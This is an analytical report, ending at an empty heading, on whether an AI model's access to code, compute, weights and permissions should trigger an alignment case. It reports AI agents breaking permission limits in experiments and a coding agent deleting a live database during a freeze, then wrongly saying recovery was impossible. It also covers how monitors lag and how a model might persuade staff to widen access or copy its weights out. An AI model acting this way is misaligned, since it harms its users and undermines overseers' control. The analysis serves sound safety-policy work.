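# Access and permissions as triggers for the duty to argue that an AI model is aligned

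## The duty to argue that a model is aligned, and what sets it off

An alignment case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an AI model will not cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Developers write one only when a model meets a condition that requires it, called a trigger. Until February 2026, the trigger used by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, depended only on a model's capabilities, not on what the model could access inside the company or was authorized to do there. Whether access and permissions should count has become a practical question because developers now use their models to work on their own code and experiments.

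### What an alignment case has to show

The alignment case's closest precedent is the safety case, which companies in nuclear power and aviation prepare before a major decision such as opening a plant. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies the evidence, and sets out the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's worked sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

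Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which critics blamed on the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. A company could follow every rule without thinking hard about whether the whole system was safe. Critics of safety cases say they produce false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. AI safety cases use newer methods, so they shouldn't be expected to provide more certainty.

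An alignment case argues that a model is aligned, while a test of dangerous abilities checks whether the model can do something harmful, such as plan a cyberattack. If it can't, the developer can make an "inability argument" that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. For a weak model, that argument may be enough. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer must instead argue either that safeguards would stop the harm or that the model will not use its ability that way.

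The claim that a model will not use an ability is much harder to support than the claim that it lacks one. Although a single success proves that an ability exists, no single result proves the absence of a harmful tendency, because a model that behaves well through a thousand tests might behave differently in real work or might have recognized that it was being tested. The developer therefore has to gather indirect evidence and explain why, taken together, it supports the claim. For example, Anthropic argues in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 both that its tests found no dangerous goals and that the model very probably could not have hidden such goals from them.

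### Why developers fixed the condition in advance

An argument of this kind takes a lot of work, and that work would be wasted on a model that can barely write a working program. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic justified its approach as proportionate, with the strictest measures for the models that pose the most risk and lighter requirements for the rest. The policy used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that Anthropic set in advance. Anthropic had judged that a model reaching one would be meaningfully riskier under the existing safeguards, so it had to improve them.

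Fixing the level beforehand also constrains the company. A developer with a finished product and a waiting market has a strong incentive to conclude that the product is fine, and a line drawn a year earlier is harder to argue around. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called this a "binary trigger" and quoted an Anthropic board member who compared it to tying oneself to the mast.

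Under version 2.2, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had examined in full. A model qualified if it had made a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithms, or if six months' worth of refinements had accumulated since the last full examination. Staff then mapped the ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, tested it, tried to draw out its best performance, and forecast how soon further work might push it over a threshold. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If they could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it.

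The company had fixed only the threshold, though. Since October 2024 it had not committed to particular tests, reasoning that tests chosen early can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It had to argue, from whatever evidence seemed best at the time, that the model was below the threshold. This took a good deal of judgment, which became difficult in early 2026.

### Capability, propensity and access

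A *capability* is something a model can do under ideal conditions, with skillful prompting and ample resources, while a *propensity* is something it tends to do in ordinary use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classes both as intrinsic to the AI system and distinguishes them from extrinsic factors, which belong to the situation people put the system in.

A company might use a model to find complaints about its products on a social media site. The model's ability to write a persuasive post is a capability, and a tendency to answer critics without being asked would be a propensity. Whether it posts anything also depends on its affordances and permissions. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to the model, such as a working connection to the site. A *permission* is an authorization to take a given action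 through an affordance, such as publishing a post.

Stix and colleagues use such a site to show how affordances and permissions can differ. One model can open the site and read everything on it but isn't allowed to post, while another is allowed to post but has no connection to the site. Neither should be posting anything yet, but different changes would let them. The unconnected model will start posting as soon as an engineer connects it, perhaps for an unrelated reason, and no further approval will be needed. The model that can only read needs a change in its authorization. If the ban on posting is only an instruction, with no technical block behind it, then whether the model posts also depends on whether it tends to follow instructions, which is a question about alignment.

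*Access* means affordances and permissions taken together. *Deployment context* means the task a model is used for and the environment in which it runs. Stix and colleagues compare two military uses, a model that transliterates archive documents and a model inside a targeting system, of which only the second is high-stakes. Similarly, the social media model could run a shoe shop's account or a flood-warning agency's account with identical access, but a false post from the agency would do far more damage.

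Developers can change a model's access much faster than they can change the model. A new capability usually takes training, but a developer may be able to grant new access with one edit to a settings file. Apollo Research, where Stix and colleagues work, had earlier concluded from this that anyone who proposes to change an AI system's affordances should have to submit the change to an audit.

### The baseline: a threshold that ignored access

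Anthropic's trigger for an alignment case was a threshold called AI R&D-4. The company created it in March 2025 by splitting an older threshold for AI research ability in two, and version 2.2 of its policy, from that May, kept it. A model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company then had to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft by most attackers short of states that target it specifically. It also had to write an alignment case, which the policy called an "affirmative case".

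In that document, Anthropic would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. It would draw, where relevant, on evidence about the model's abilities and alignment and on safeguards such as monitoring, and set out its overall reasoning. Anthropic expected to have to make a similar case at the next threshold, AI R&D-5, where AI would compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

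Anthropic tied this duty to research ability because a model able to do AI research might accelerate the field beyond what current risk assessment can handle. Anthropic also saw research skill as an early sign of general autonomy, and an alignment case addresses the risk that a highly autonomous model has bad aims.

The threshold contained no condition on access. It depended on whether a model could do a remote researcher's job if it had a company account, a codebase and some computing power, regardless of whether anyone had actually given it those things. The threshold would therefore have required a full alignment case for a model above it that only answered questions in a chat window, but not for a model slightly below it that was free to rewrite the code that trains its successors.

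Measuring ability this way makes sense when the concern is misuse by outsiders. When Anthropic tested for dangerous abilities, it assumed that someone might steal the weights or talk the model out of its restrictions, and the developer's limits on access don't constrain someone who has stolen the weights. This reasoning applies less well to the model's own conduct inside the company, where the access the developer grants determines much of what the model could do.

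### Claude Opus 4.6 and the finding of February 2026

The AI R&D-4 threshold was hardest to apply to Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. In a notice dated February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model did not cross the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had given a similar warning in its *System Card* (2025) for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

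Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so these tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. On one test, which involved speeding up low-level code, the model achieved a 427-fold improvement. Anthropic had set 300-fold as the equivalent of 40 hours of expert work. The model did this using an experimental scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, and scored more than twice as high as it did with the standard one.

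That left a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether, with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools, the model could more likely than not stand in for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted those five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It published the result as zero out of 16.

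METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized the same survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of a broader risk report that Anthropic issued that month. One of the five never directly answered the question, so "none of the participants" overstated the result. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought the idea absurd would have given the same answer as someone who put the chance at 45 percent. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, though METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report of such automation.

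The finding was probably right, but Anthropic published only weak evidence for it, and a duty that depends on such a finding is unreliable. Anthropic partly avoided the problem. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard AI R&D-4 required, for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it kept the promise with Opus 4.6. In practice, this swapped one question about ability, whether the model can replace a researcher, for an easier one, whether it is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

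Two weeks after the notice, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a complete rewrite. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and its 2026 rules include a threshold that refers to high-stakes settings. The older rule is still the clearest example of a trigger based on ability alone.

The survey also suggests that the rule left out the tools and access a model is given. Several respondents thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job but that its tools, scaffolding and grasp of context held it back. A developer can partly supply these. Anthropic tried to set them aside, judging that the model would fall short of a human engineer "even if given the same information and access". But the score doubled with a better scaffold, which shows how hard it is to measure ability separately from the setup around the model. Meanwhile, the company was already using the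 model heavily for coding and for generating data. A developer can, at least in principle, check which systems the model can reach and what it may do there much faster than it can settle whether the model matches a junior researcher. Should the duty to produce an alignment case depend on access as well as ability, and how much access should trigger it?

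## Why access changes the risk from the same model

A model can affect the world only through what people have connected it to, so the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) explains why by tracing the harm an AI system might do back to its causes. The harm comes from the system's behavior, which depends on its affordances, capabilities and propensities. Training produces the capabilities and propensities, and earlier decisions about data, computing power and experiment design shape the training. An auditor can look for problems at any of these points.

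Earlier proposals for auditing AI relied heavily on the distinction between training and deployment. Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research think this distinction matters only because it roughly corresponds to a difference in affordances. A deployed model usually has more affordances than a model in training, but a model that learns by talking to real people can do damage during training.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

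A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any possible affordances. A trained chatbot that is stored but not running still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation. A system's *contextual capabilities* are what it can do with the affordances it currently has. If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one.

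*Reachable capabilities* are the contextual capabilities plus anything the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator, so six-digit addition is reachable. All contextual capabilities are therefore reachable, and all reachable capabilities are also absolute capabilities.

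Much of the practical difficulty comes from the gap between contextual and reachable capabilities. An engineer who gives a model a browser may be thinking only of web pages, but the model can also use an online calculator and any other service it can find and operate through the browser. A list of granted tools can therefore understate what a capable system could do with them.

Sharkey and colleagues apply these terms to AI systems, meaning a model together with its standing instructions, its scaffolding prompts and any database it consults. Changing the instructions, prompts or database can change absolute capabilities. For example, a system may learn to use a hacking tool if someone adds the tool's manual to its instructions. Adding a connection enlarges the other two sets of capabilities without changing the absolute ones. Scaffolding can do both, because the system can learn from the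 scaffold's prompts and connect to other things through its software. This helps explain why Anthropic had trouble judging Claude Opus 4.6 apart from its tools, since a better scaffold may have raised the model's ability, its access or both.

### More scrutiny for more of either

Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", meaning that one can change while the other stays fixed. During training on a fixed collection of text, a language model may become far more capable, but it can still only output predictions about the text. Connecting the finished model to the internet gives it more affordances without making it more capable. Because either change can raise the potential for harm, Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the amount of auditing should rise with either.

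Sharkey and colleagues' argument implies that more access calls for more scrutiny, but they don't work out how much extra access calls for as much scrutiny as a given gain in ability. Someone writing a rule would need at least a rough answer.

They want an audit before anyone widens a system's affordances, including a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests. Releasing the system to more people or loosening a guardrail would count as widening them. They want developers to release systems in stages, with an audit before each stage, so that testers can estimate what a system can do before it gets very large affordances. They would also have regulators approve an experiment in advance if it involved a highly capable system, a large set of affordances or a large computing budget, so wide access alone could trigger that review.

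A very capable system's access depends partly on its capability. Valuable models attract thieves, and a very capable system might copy itself out of the company, so high capability raises the chance that a system gains affordances nobody intended. Sharkey and colleagues also imagine a dangerous system that can only communicate with researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capabilities are tiny, but if it can persuade one of the researchers to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities are large. Narrow access is therefore reassuring only if the model couldn't escape it or persuade someone to widen it, and checking this again requires measuring capability.

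### Evidence that access matters, and that it isn't everything

Sharkey and colleagues support their claim with definitions and examples. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports a relevant experiment. The team put five AI models through simulated office and engineering jobs, such as sorting a mailbox without deleting any messages. Every job could be finished in a permitted way. The team varied how urgent the job was, whether the model could still see the limits on what it was allowed to do, and whether the simulation made a forbidden action technically possible. In real work, a model can stop seeing those limits when a long job overflows its working memory and the surrounding software replaces the early history with a summary.

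In 1,200 runs covering every combination of conditions, no model broke a limit when the forbidden action was impossible. This is true by definition, since Ying and colleagues counted only unauthorized actions that took effect in the simulation. When the action was possible, models broke the limits in 9.33 percent of runs if the limits were in view and in 55 percent if the summary had left them out. Urgency made little difference.

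Ying and colleagues then tested models on ten new jobs, all with the forbidden action available. Models broke the limits in 62 percent of runs when the limits were missing and in none when they were restored, with access unchanged. With the limits missing, the rate ranged from 30 percent for one model to 92 percent for another, though both had the same access. Access determined what could go wrong, but how often it did depended on the model and the information it had. The zero rate is less reassuring about misalignment, because these models broke the limits after losing their instructions, whereas a model with aims of its own might act against instructions it can still see.

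Access can also make up for a lack of exceptional ability. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing unintended aims, on the premise that this would require, among other things, being as stealthy as the stealthiest people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers, disputes that premise. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

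According to the reviewers, both disasters resulted from access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary checks. Neither required stealth. These were accidents, so they are weak evidence about how often a saboteur would succeed. But they show that one bad change made through a privileged pathway can get through ordinary review and do enormous damage.

### The DAP framework

Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine new access, whereas Stix and colleagues mostly want people to grant less access. Their DAP (deployment context, affordances and permissions) framework is a procedure for reducing the risk of losing control of an AI system. They reserve the term "loss of control" for events that do great damage and are costly to contain, including human extinction. If a coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions, they class that as only a "deviation".

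The usual approach had started with the model's capabilities and propensities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for instance, named two key requirements for loss of control: a system must be able to undermine human control, and it must use that ability. Stix and colleagues agreed that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but gave three reasons why nobody could yet use capability thresholds for this purpose.

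Researchers disagree about which abilities matter. Most lists include deception and skill at AI research, and some add persuasion or hacking. Researchers also disagree about what each ability consists of, such as whether a model that can survive and adapt by itself must also be able to copy itself to be dangerous. Nobody knows at what level an ability becomes dangerous, so companies use different stand-ins. Anthropic asked whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind asked whether AI had substantially sped up AI development. Separate thresholds would also miss two abilities that each fall short but might be dangerous together.

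These are good reasons to think capability thresholds are incomplete, but they are still useful because a company can set a threshold and act when a model crosses it. The gap they leave has become more pressing. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues noted that experts thought existing models were incapable of causing loss of control. A year later, in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) reported a first series of real incidents that they class as containable loss of control. All of them began with AI that companies were using internally.

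The DAP procedure begins with the deployment context. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and if failures could spread before anyone stops them, because the setting is too complex or leaves too little time to respond. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military uses and AI research as high-stakes. The deployer works out how a failure could spread to connected systems and whether the remaining risk outweighs the benefits. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

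The deployer then asks of each affordance and permission whether the task needs it, what the model could do with it (including things nobody wants), and whether the model could persuade someone to give it more access. For permissions, the deployer also weighs the loss of oversight, because a model with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing. The deployer repeats this review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

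Stix and colleagues give the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. The initial proposal gives it access to the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, with permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. They remove internet access because the user can supply any information needed for a reply. They also remove permission to delete, because archiving clears an inbox just as well and the user can undo it. They then narrow the remaining permissions, so the assistant might see only whether a time slot is free, open only one folder of files, and need approval before it sends anything. Some of these limits make the assistant less useful, and the user has to decide whether they are worth it.

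### Least privilege

These cuts apply the principle of least privilege, a standard rule in computer security that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) traces the rule to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. The rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because such a model might need so many things.

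Pistillo, Faraone and Herman propose working backward from a model's mistakes. In their example, an assistant at an intelligence agency has notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines carry no classification marking. An analyst with only a secret clearance asks for a summary. The assistant should suggest markings for a person to check and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. It would be wrong to write markings into the notes without a check or to summarize unmarked lines. The agency can remove the permissions to do those two things, and the assistant can still respond correctly.

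This is one invented question, and it assumes that the technical controls work. The method also identifies only the access involved in mistakes that the test's writers thought to include. Still, a deployer can start with it without having a complete list of what the model can access.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues concede two long-term weaknesses in the DAP framework. Limiting a model's access also makes it less useful, so companies and governments will have stronger reasons to loosen the limits as models improve. More advanced models may also persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody can currently foresee.

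They expect these pressures to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which a sufficiently capable system has, or could get by itself, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control once something triggers it. They compare this to sitting on a powder keg. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system fails. As an example of a malfunction, they cite early language models that, when asked about one rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead.

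From there, Stix and colleagues think that most paths eventually end in loss of control, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. Their argument doesn't fully support this conclusion. Small risks do add up over time, but Stix and colleagues don't estimate how large these risks are, and they accept that monitoring and other safeguards might prevent a disaster indefinitely. They argue more persuasively that each change in a model's abilities or access changes the risk, so an earlier judgment that the model was safe may no longer hold.

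### Does a risk from access create a duty to argue?

Sharkey and colleagues propose an audit when a model gets new access, and Stix and colleagues propose restrictions. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues want companies to disclose access, including how much computing power AI agents can use at their own discretion. None of this work proposes that wide access should oblige a developer to write an alignment case. Someone who accepts that access affects risk could support any of these measures without also requiring one.

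Restricting a model's access usually takes less work than arguing that the model can be trusted with it. A company worried that its email assistant might delete something important can remove the permission to delete in a minute, whereas showing that the assistant would never misuse that permission could take months. It makes sense for developers to restrict access first and argue only about the access they want to keep. If Stix and colleagues are right about commercial pressure, developers will want to keep a good deal of access, and more over time.

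An alignment case also addresses only some of the risk that access creates. A bug in an ordinary backup program could be ruinous if the program has the right to erase every server in a company. The program needs testing and spare copies, not an argument about its aims. The same goes for a weak model with wide access, for which an inability argument may be enough. Knight Capital's losses are a reason for care with all privileged systems, but only some of those systems have aims that call for such an argument, which counts against a trigger based on access alone.

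A less obvious problem with borrowing from the DAP framework is that a trigger has to specify how much access is dangerous, and the framework doesn't. If an assistant doesn't need the internet, the deployer can disconnect it and be safer whatever the danger level is. Setting a level for access is no easier than setting one for capability, because access is no better understood. Stix and colleagues list as open questions which combinations of capability, propensity and access compound each other, and which affordances and permissions high-stakes uses require. Their procedure also still involves some measurement of capability, since the deployer has to judge whether the model could manipulate people into granting it more access.

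The best support for tying the duty to risk comes from older safety engineering, where a more critical system needs a more rigorous argument. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case judged how critical the system was by the severity of the possible harm, the exposure to it and how far people could control it. They could not determine the exposure because Google DeepMind had not made clear whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The model would be the same either way, but a much weaker argument might be enough for deployment only within Google DeepMind. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk thresholds for general-purpose AI as combining capabilities with other factors, including impact and reach.

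A safety case also covers only the setting it describes. If a developer argues that a model is safe with read-only access to some documents and then lets it edit code, the old argument doesn't cover the new situation, even if the model hasn't changed. This is a strong reason to require a developer to revise an existing alignment case when it gives a model new access. It is a weaker reason to require a first case from a developer whose model may not be able to do much harm.

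The better argument for a first alignment case is about the model's propensity to do damage. If a model is capable of serious damage and its developer doesn't want to remove the access that makes the damage possible, the developer can't argue that the model lacks the ability or the opportunity. It has to show that the model would not do the damage or that someone would stop it in time. The models in Ying and colleagues' experiment behaved very differently with the same access, so a list of permissions isn't enough to show what a model would do. The developer needs an argument about the model itself, such as an alignment case.

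This reasoning supports a duty that depends on both ability and access, but it does not establish which kinds of access should count. Reading a calendar and editing the code that trains the next model both require access, but a sensible rule would treat them differently.

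## Kinds of access: code, compute, weights and permission to act

The four kinds of access that matter most for catastrophic risk are internal code, computing power, model weights, and broad permission to act on someone's behalf. They differ in what a model could damage, how hard the damage would be to undo, and how easily an outsider could check what access the model has. Ease of checking matters a great deal when writing rules, because a limit on access is useless if nobody can tell when a developer has passed it.

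### Internal code

An AI company's codebase includes the programs that train, test and monitor its models. A model that can change this code could add a security hole, skew a safety test or alter the training of its successor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses companies' own publications to reconstruct how coding agents work inside a typical AI company. In this reconstruction, the agents can read the code of their own safeguards and have the technical means to try to change it.

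Permission to read code is the weakest kind of code access, though a model that reads the monitoring code can learn what the monitors miss. A stronger permission lets the model propose changes, which an engineer must approve before merging into the shared code. The strongest lets the model merge its own changes without review.

The quality of the review determines how much safer the middle option is. Carlucci and colleagues suspect that reviewers are less independent than they look. A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and so tends to check that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it afresh. They think even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would do this.

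A rule could use information that companies already record, such as which parts of the codebase an agent can write to and what share of its changes were merged without human approval. The rule would have to name the sensitive parts, since writing to the company's website is much less dangerous than writing to its training code. The quality of review would be harder to observe, because a log shows that an engineer approved a change but not whether the engineer understood it.

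### Computing power

Computing power, or compute, lets a model run programs on a large scale. With enough of it, a model could train another model or run extra copies of itself.

A weak grant lets the model run short jobs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on a fixed budget. A stronger one lets it submit jobs to the company's main cluster of chips, where a person decides whether to run them. The strongest lets it launch training runs by itself and choose their data and goal. The publications that Carlucci and colleagues drew on describe sandboxes that keep agents off the general cluster during training and testing. They also describe a research project in which many agents work in parallel and share their code and findings.

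Compute is the easiest kind of access to measure, because a cluster's software normally records which account ran each job, on how many chips and for how long. A rule could therefore cap how much compute an agent may use without approval. But it is hard to tell from the amount what the compute is for. Processing a huge archive of text may take far more compute than fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further), even though only the fine-tuning changes how a model behaves. The rule would also have to depend on whether the agent can start training a model that the company will go on to use.

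### Model weights

A model has access to its own weights if it can read, copy or change the files that hold them. It can run without this access. If a model sent a copy of its weights out of the company, that copy could run where the company couldn't monitor it or shut it down. If it changed the files, the change would affect every copy of the model that the company ran from them.

An agent that can only query another model and read its answers has no access to that model's weights. With limited access, it could load the weights for an experiment on a machine with no outside connection. With broad access, it could send the weights elsewhere or replace the version the company uses.

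Developers already guard weights more closely than most other assets. The controls Carlucci and colleagues list include limits on outgoing data, approval by several people for the most sensitive assets, hardware security keys and separate networks. Because the weight files are very large, a limit on outgoing data slows copying and makes it easier to notice. Carlucci and colleagues considered a scenario in which an agent leaks data through the side effects of ordinary work, but dropped it as unrealistic under these controls.

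However, companies say these protections defend against non-state outsiders and unsophisticated insiders. A very capable model with an employee's privileges might be closer to a sophisticated insider.

Few people or programs should need to access the weights, so a rule could use a yes-or-no test of whether any AI agent can read or write the weight files of a model in use. But an agent that edits the training code can change the next model's weights without opening those files, so a rule that treated code and weights separately would miss this route.

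### Permission to act

Broad permission to act covers everything a model may do in someone's name, such as logging in with their credentials, sending email, spending money or giving instructions to other AI systems. The possible harm is hard to bound because a model that can send email can ask people to do things it can't do itself, and a model that controls other agents can use their access as well as its own.

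OpenAI has published a scale for this kind of access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four settings for an app that a user has connected:

- ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes any change.
- It reads freely but asks before making changes.
- It takes low-risk actions without asking, while riskier ones may need confirmation.
- It takes any supported action without further approval, which OpenAI labels as carrying "elevated risk".

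Actions may need more review if they affect another service, expose sensitive information or are difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending a message, deleting a file, changing security settings and making a purchase. A rule for developers could use the same test of whether an action can be undone, which is easier to apply than a general test of danger.

The intermediate levels of such a scale are hard to build. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who considered hiring a personal assistant and noticed "how few of our existing structures support intermediate permissions". She could either let the assistant act fully on her behalf, which would also let them defraud her, or give them too little access to do anything useful. Many accounts still offer only these two options.

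An AI agent with strong permissions can cause harm without exceptional ability or bad intent, as a small accident in July 2025 showed. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, spent 12 days building a program with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day he found the agent had deleted a live company database during a declared freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it.

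These accounts contain no evidence of a hidden aim. The agent may have invented its answer about restoring the data, or may not have had the information that restoring it was possible. The freeze was an instruction that no technical barrier enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "[u]nacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduced, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. It fixed the problem by changing the agent's access, without anyone having to argue about the agent's aims.

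The observable facts a rule can use are the accounts an agent has access to, the actions it can take in each, and the share of those actions it takes without asking for approval. These facts cover only what the agent does directly, since nobody can list in advance everything that might result from an email it sends.

### Copies, running time, approval and reliance

The same access becomes more dangerous when more copies of a model have it, when they run for longer, and when nobody approves their actions. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent does something seriously harmful once in every million actions. One copy taking 1,000 actions a day would do so about once in three years. A thousand copies would do so about once a day. If people checked every action beforehand and caught nine in ten of the harmful ones, the rate would fall to about once in ten days.

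This arithmetic is probably too optimistic because it treats the copies as independent. They share weights, so a situation that confuses one may confuse all of them. If the model had a hidden aim, every copy would probably have it.

When a model has access to code, more copies of it write more changes for the same number of reviewers. A model that controls a compute budget may be able to decide how many copies there are. A single bad change to the weights affects all the copies at once. If an agent has permission to act, a long run gives it time to use one account to reach another.

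Approval also becomes a weaker check as tasks get longer. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses its Mythos Preview model for tasks lasting hours or a day. People check such work at a few fixed points, so the agent does more between checks on longer tasks. Automated monitors can review far more than people can, but at both Anthropic and OpenAI they mostly review a session after it ends. OpenAI reported a delay of about 30 minutes, and Anthropic's staff were reading roughly thirty summaries a week. A warning may therefore arrive after an engineer has merged the code. *Safety and approvals*, by the French developer Mistral AI, acknowledges a similar limit in the company's own product, warning users that the stop button comes with "no guarantee" and that they should treat an action as done once it has reached an outside system.

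Reliance on AI agents makes their access harder to take away, though it doesn't make a harmful action more likely. A company whose agents write most of its code may be unable to switch them off without halting its own work, and it will be slow to do so on mere suspicion. A rule could require companies to report the number of copies, the length of the longest unattended run and the share of actions that a person approved. Reliance is harder to measure, though a company could learn a good deal about it by switching the agents off for a day.

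### The hazards of a coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues asked what could go wrong with such an agent even when a company has sensible safeguards. They modeled a generic developer with monitoring, code review, sandboxes and secured weights. They then examined it with three methods from older safety engineering, which are used to find accidents caused by interactions among people, software and procedures, including accidents in which no single part breaks.

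Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for finding gaps in a description of how an organization is supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues assembled such a description from companies' safety frameworks and reports and from the law, and found about 50 points to question. The published material was fairly detailed about controls such as sandboxes and monitors, but much less detailed about who decides what those controls should allow.

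In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts go through each instruction that a person or machine can give and work out what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. For example, an order to shut down an agent might come too late because the warning sat in a queue or the company's procedure took too long. The team generated about 250 such scenarios with the help of a language model, then grouped them into about 30 types.

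The analysis is based on eight hazards. An agent may have more permissions than its task needs, or work on problems outside the range for which it has been validated. Its output may be used without an independent check. Monitoring data may reach people only through automated filters. Safeguards may fall behind the model's ability or autonomy, and the agent may work too fast for anyone to detect a problem and step in. The model may influence the tests, monitoring tools or training data that people use to judge it. And the company may come to depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown.

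Only the first of these is about permissions alone. Most of the others are about supervision, so a company can make an agent's existing access more dangerous by supervising it less, without granting any new permissions.

Analysts can use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how that might happen gradually, through ordinary variations that add up even when every part works as designed. Suppose that over some months, staff grant a few exceptions to the permission rules, delete alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken oversight of the agent. Meanwhile, people start to judge the agent's new work against its own earlier code and tests.

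The agent's abilities can also change overnight when the company installs a new model, while the monitors remain tuned to the old one. A trigger based only on new grants of access would miss this change. It would also miss the slow accumulation of exceptions unless somebody kept a running total.

In the public record, Carlucci and colleagues could find no named person or team responsible for the policy on what a model may access, including decisions to widen that access over time. Nor could they find who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, who reports incidents to the regulator, or who may pause or restrict a model. One official had authority to allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but the documents named nobody with authority to cut that use back. Companies may well have such people and not have disclosed them. For an access rule, the most important gap is the lack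 of a named person or team responsible for access, because a duty that begins when access widens depends on somebody noticing the change.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest figures that would help, including the number and age of permission exceptions, the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the delay between an alert and a response, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Because these details could help an attacker, they propose publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

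The study identifies possible hazards but doesn't show that any company has them. The team had no operating data, so it declined to rank the hazards. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved, including the agent, is doing their best, so the drift it describes involves no scheming. That drift matters for an alignment case because it could give a misaligned model opportunities that nobody decided to give it.

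### Access that customers grant

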